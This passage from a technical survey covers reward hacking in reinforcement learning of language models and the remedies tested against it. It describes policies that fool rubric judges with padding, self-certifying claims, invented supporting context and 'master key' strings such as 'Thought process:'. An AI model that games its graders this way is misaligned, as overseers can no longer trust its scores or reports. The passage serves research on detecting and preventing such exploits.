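The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. Updating the rubric helped more than the general rule did, but the policy still lost about nine in ten comparisons.

The use of a weighted sum may explain these weak results, because a padded answer can make up for failing the criterion against padding by meeting several others. In *AdvancedIF* and in the method of Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, an answer with a single violation loses the entire reward. Ryu and colleagues didn't try such a penalty with their general criteria.

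DR Tulu and AMARIS also update rubrics. DR Tulu adds criteria for undesirable behavior that appears in the policy's responses, and AMARIS keeps a record of recurring failures and revises both criteria and weights. Any such method depends on a model detecting the habit, and a "feel free" closing seems harmless in a single response. OnlineRubrics has an advantage because it also uses a control response, but a difference of one polite sentence could still seem too small to deserve a criterion.

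### What the judge reads and has to show

Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, which makes it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself and ignore the response. The table gives the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B over the ten master keys.

| Test set | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
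| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt nearly eliminated the errors in mathematics but did little for the open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for mathematics, since in other subjects a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Even in mathematics it doesn't always work. When Lyu and colleagues left out the question, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Thought process:" as correct on most problems.

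Requiring the judge to quote evidence addresses self-certification more directly. When Wang, Shi and colleagues told the judge to quote supporting text and ignore bare claims, the average score of their self-certifying policy fell by roughly half. But they used these instructions only to regrade finished responses. Training with them would reward a policy for writing text that the judge can quote, and the policy could invent that text. The policy in Su's experiment learned to invent support in its "Key context" sections.

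The exploit did not appear in later runs with Su's shorter, five-line judge prompt. This is weak evidence that the new prompt prevents it, because the exploit had appeared in only 1 of 16 runs with the old prompt.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, restricted the evidence further for questions about images. If a program can check a criterion, a language model first extracts the relevant value, such as a time or a number, from the response without seeing the correct value. The program then compares the two. For other criteria, a judge reads the response and a reference text but never sees the image, so it can't work out the answer from the image and give the response credit for it.

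They audited this design with deliberately bad responses, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often the scorer gave undeserved credit.

| Scorer | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted evidence | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible too | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

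Accuracy on normal responses was about 95% in every case, so the restrictions did not lower it. However, nearly a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. The success rate was 21.4% on the criteria that a program checked, compared with 13.7% on the criteria left to the judge. The program compares values exactly, but the model that extracts those values can still make mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also used the method in full GRPO runs without a KL penalty. Across three training datasets, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with a reward for the final answer alone. The runs also changed the rubric and how scores were combined, so the gain can't be attributed to the restricted evidence. The benchmarks also don't measure whether any stock phrase spread.

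### Removing a direction inside a reward model

A developer can also edit a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. Before such a model outputs its score, it has turned the prompt and response into a vector $h$. The researchers collected examples with and without an unwanted trait, averaged the vectors of each group and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along it, an operation called null-space projection:

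$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the final score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, and adding a phrase shifts $h$ by a vector $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ always points along $p$, the projection removes the phrase's whole bonus. Any part of $\Delta$ that points elsewhere can still earn reward. The projection also deletes any useful information that lies along $p$.

One of the traits was hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Projection reduced this drop in all five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%. It fell only to 69.3% when the researchers removed directions for length, the position of an answer in a list, or all three traits together.

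The length correction also worked when the reward models picked the best of 64 responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

Projection did not work well on two biases. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred agreement with a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Projection couldn't reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other harm. The reward models also had weak preferences for text typical of particular language models, a bias that Fein and colleagues class as too complex for a single direction to capture.

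Projection can also do harm if it removes too much. In a test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, the scores of one reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a correlation of 0.350 with correctness. Full projection cut this to 0.129, while projection at half strength left it almost unchanged at 0.353.

A fixed phrase is more like a hedge than like agreement, because a researcher can add it without changing the answer. That makes openers and self-certifications promising targets for this kind of edit. However, Fein and colleagues didn't test them or train a policy against an edited reward model. Such a policy might learn a paraphrase that shifts $h$ in a slightly different direction.

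### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how criterion scores are combined into a reward. In an ordinary rubric reward, a policy that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easy ones. The proposed method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. For a medical emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, examining the patient and deciding where to send them. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and a response that triggers it loses the credit for that group.

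Suppose a disclaimer criterion has a weight of 0.1. In a weighted sum, meeting it always adds 0.1 to the reward. If it is grouped with three other criteria of the same weight, and the group adds 0.4 only when all four are met, the disclaimer's expected value depends on how often the response meets the other three. If the policy meets each of those half the time, independently, the disclaimer adds 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.05 on average. At 90% each, it adds 0.29. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for an easy phrase in a poor answer but increases it in a nearly complete one.

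The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. They measured how much of HealthBench's detailed rubrics the answers covered, and how appropriate the answers were by physician-written criteria not used in training. One criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
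| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In medicine, ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. Asking the judge for one overall score did just as well and needs no groups. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

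Credit for different groups still adds up, so adding material can still raise the reward. The ProRubric policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The experiments didn't examine stock phrases. A self-certification could even become more valuable, because an answer that uses one to hide a single unmet criterion would receive the weight of the whole group.

The method that Ryu and colleagues propose, FORK, charges for every sentence that does no work. A language model splits the answer into sentences. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so repetition earns little. A sentence counts if its credit is above a threshold and its claims are correct. *Precision* $P$ is the share of sentences that count, *recall* $C$ is the ordinary weighted share of criteria met, and the reward combines them:

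$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall matter equally. An answer of ten sentences, eight of which count, that meets 60% of the weighted criteria gets a reward of 0.686. Adding "This answer meets every requirement." lowers precision to 8/11 and the reward to 0.658. The claim would increase the reward only if it misled the judge into raising recall above 0.65. In an answer of 40 sentences with the same initial precision, raising recall above 0.612 would be enough. FORK should therefore deter a claim that brings a small gain, but not one that brings as large a gain as the claims in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment.

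On the medical questions, the FORK policy won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model, against 3.1% for the standard reward. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters. Recall was slightly lower, at 32.5% instead of 35.7%. The comparison used a prompt that penalizes padding, but the policy also won 84.8% of the time with a different prompt. A simpler reward, based on whether a judge rated the answer better overall than the original model's, reached a 65.4% win rate but only 27.5% recall.

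FORK discards greetings, headings and transitions before it computes precision, so it does not penalize openers of these kinds. Deciding which sentences are necessary is also hard. The training judge's direct verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, so Ryu and colleagues switched to dividing credit among sentences.

### Changing the policy's starting point

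The remaining option is to make the phrase rarer before reinforcement learning begins, without changing the scorer. Wang, Shi and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for this. With the same judge, self-certification became widespread after supervised fine-tuning but stayed rare after on-policy distillation.

A developer who can't switch methods can sample the starting policy, count how often the phrase appears, and delete examples that contain it from the fine-tuning data. Suppose the phrase appears in 1 of 541 responses and has an average advantage of 0.08, so that it must occur about 160 times before that advantage can be distinguished from noise. At 4,096 responses per step, those occurrences take about 21 steps to collect. If cleaning the data makes the phrase a hundred times rarer, they take about 2,100 steps, which is longer than most of the runs that produced such phrases.

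Cleaning the earlier training data delays the phrase without removing the reward for it. A longer run, a larger bonus or a paraphrase that survived the cleaning could bring it back. The supervised policy that learned to write outlines shows that a different starting point can lead to a different exploit.

Without reinforcement learning, the policy has no scorer to exploit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, supervised fine-tuning on published example answers raised Qwen3-4B's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, well above every version trained with a rubric reward. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model also learns whatever stock phrases the examples contain.

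### How far the tests went

The table lists what researchers tested each remedy on and whether they used it while training a policy with reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Tested on | Full reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated openers labeled NO | Ten master keys | Not in the main results |
| Rearranged preference pairs | A planted "Sure, here is the response:" | No, only selection among sampled answers |
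| Two added criteria and a fine-tuned judge | Self-certifications | Yes, compared by examples only |
| Kimi K2's rules | Opening praise and self-justification | Yes, no figures given with the rules |
| Zero score for detected praise | Praise of the question and self-praise | Yes, described without figures |
| Rubrics updated during training | Padding in general | Yes |
| Question left out of the prompt | Ten master keys | No |
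| Quoted evidence | Self-certifications | No, only regrading |
| Five-line judge prompt | Headings with invented context | Yes, without a controlled comparison |
| Restricted evidence | Incomplete, wrong and adversarial answers | Yes, together with other changes |
| Null-space projection | Hedging, length and answer position | No, only scoring and selection |
| Protocol-level rubrics | Named items, needless tests and padding | Yes |
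| Precision objective | Unnecessary or false sentences | Yes |
| Distillation before reinforcement learning | Self-certifications and outlines | Yes, on one dataset |
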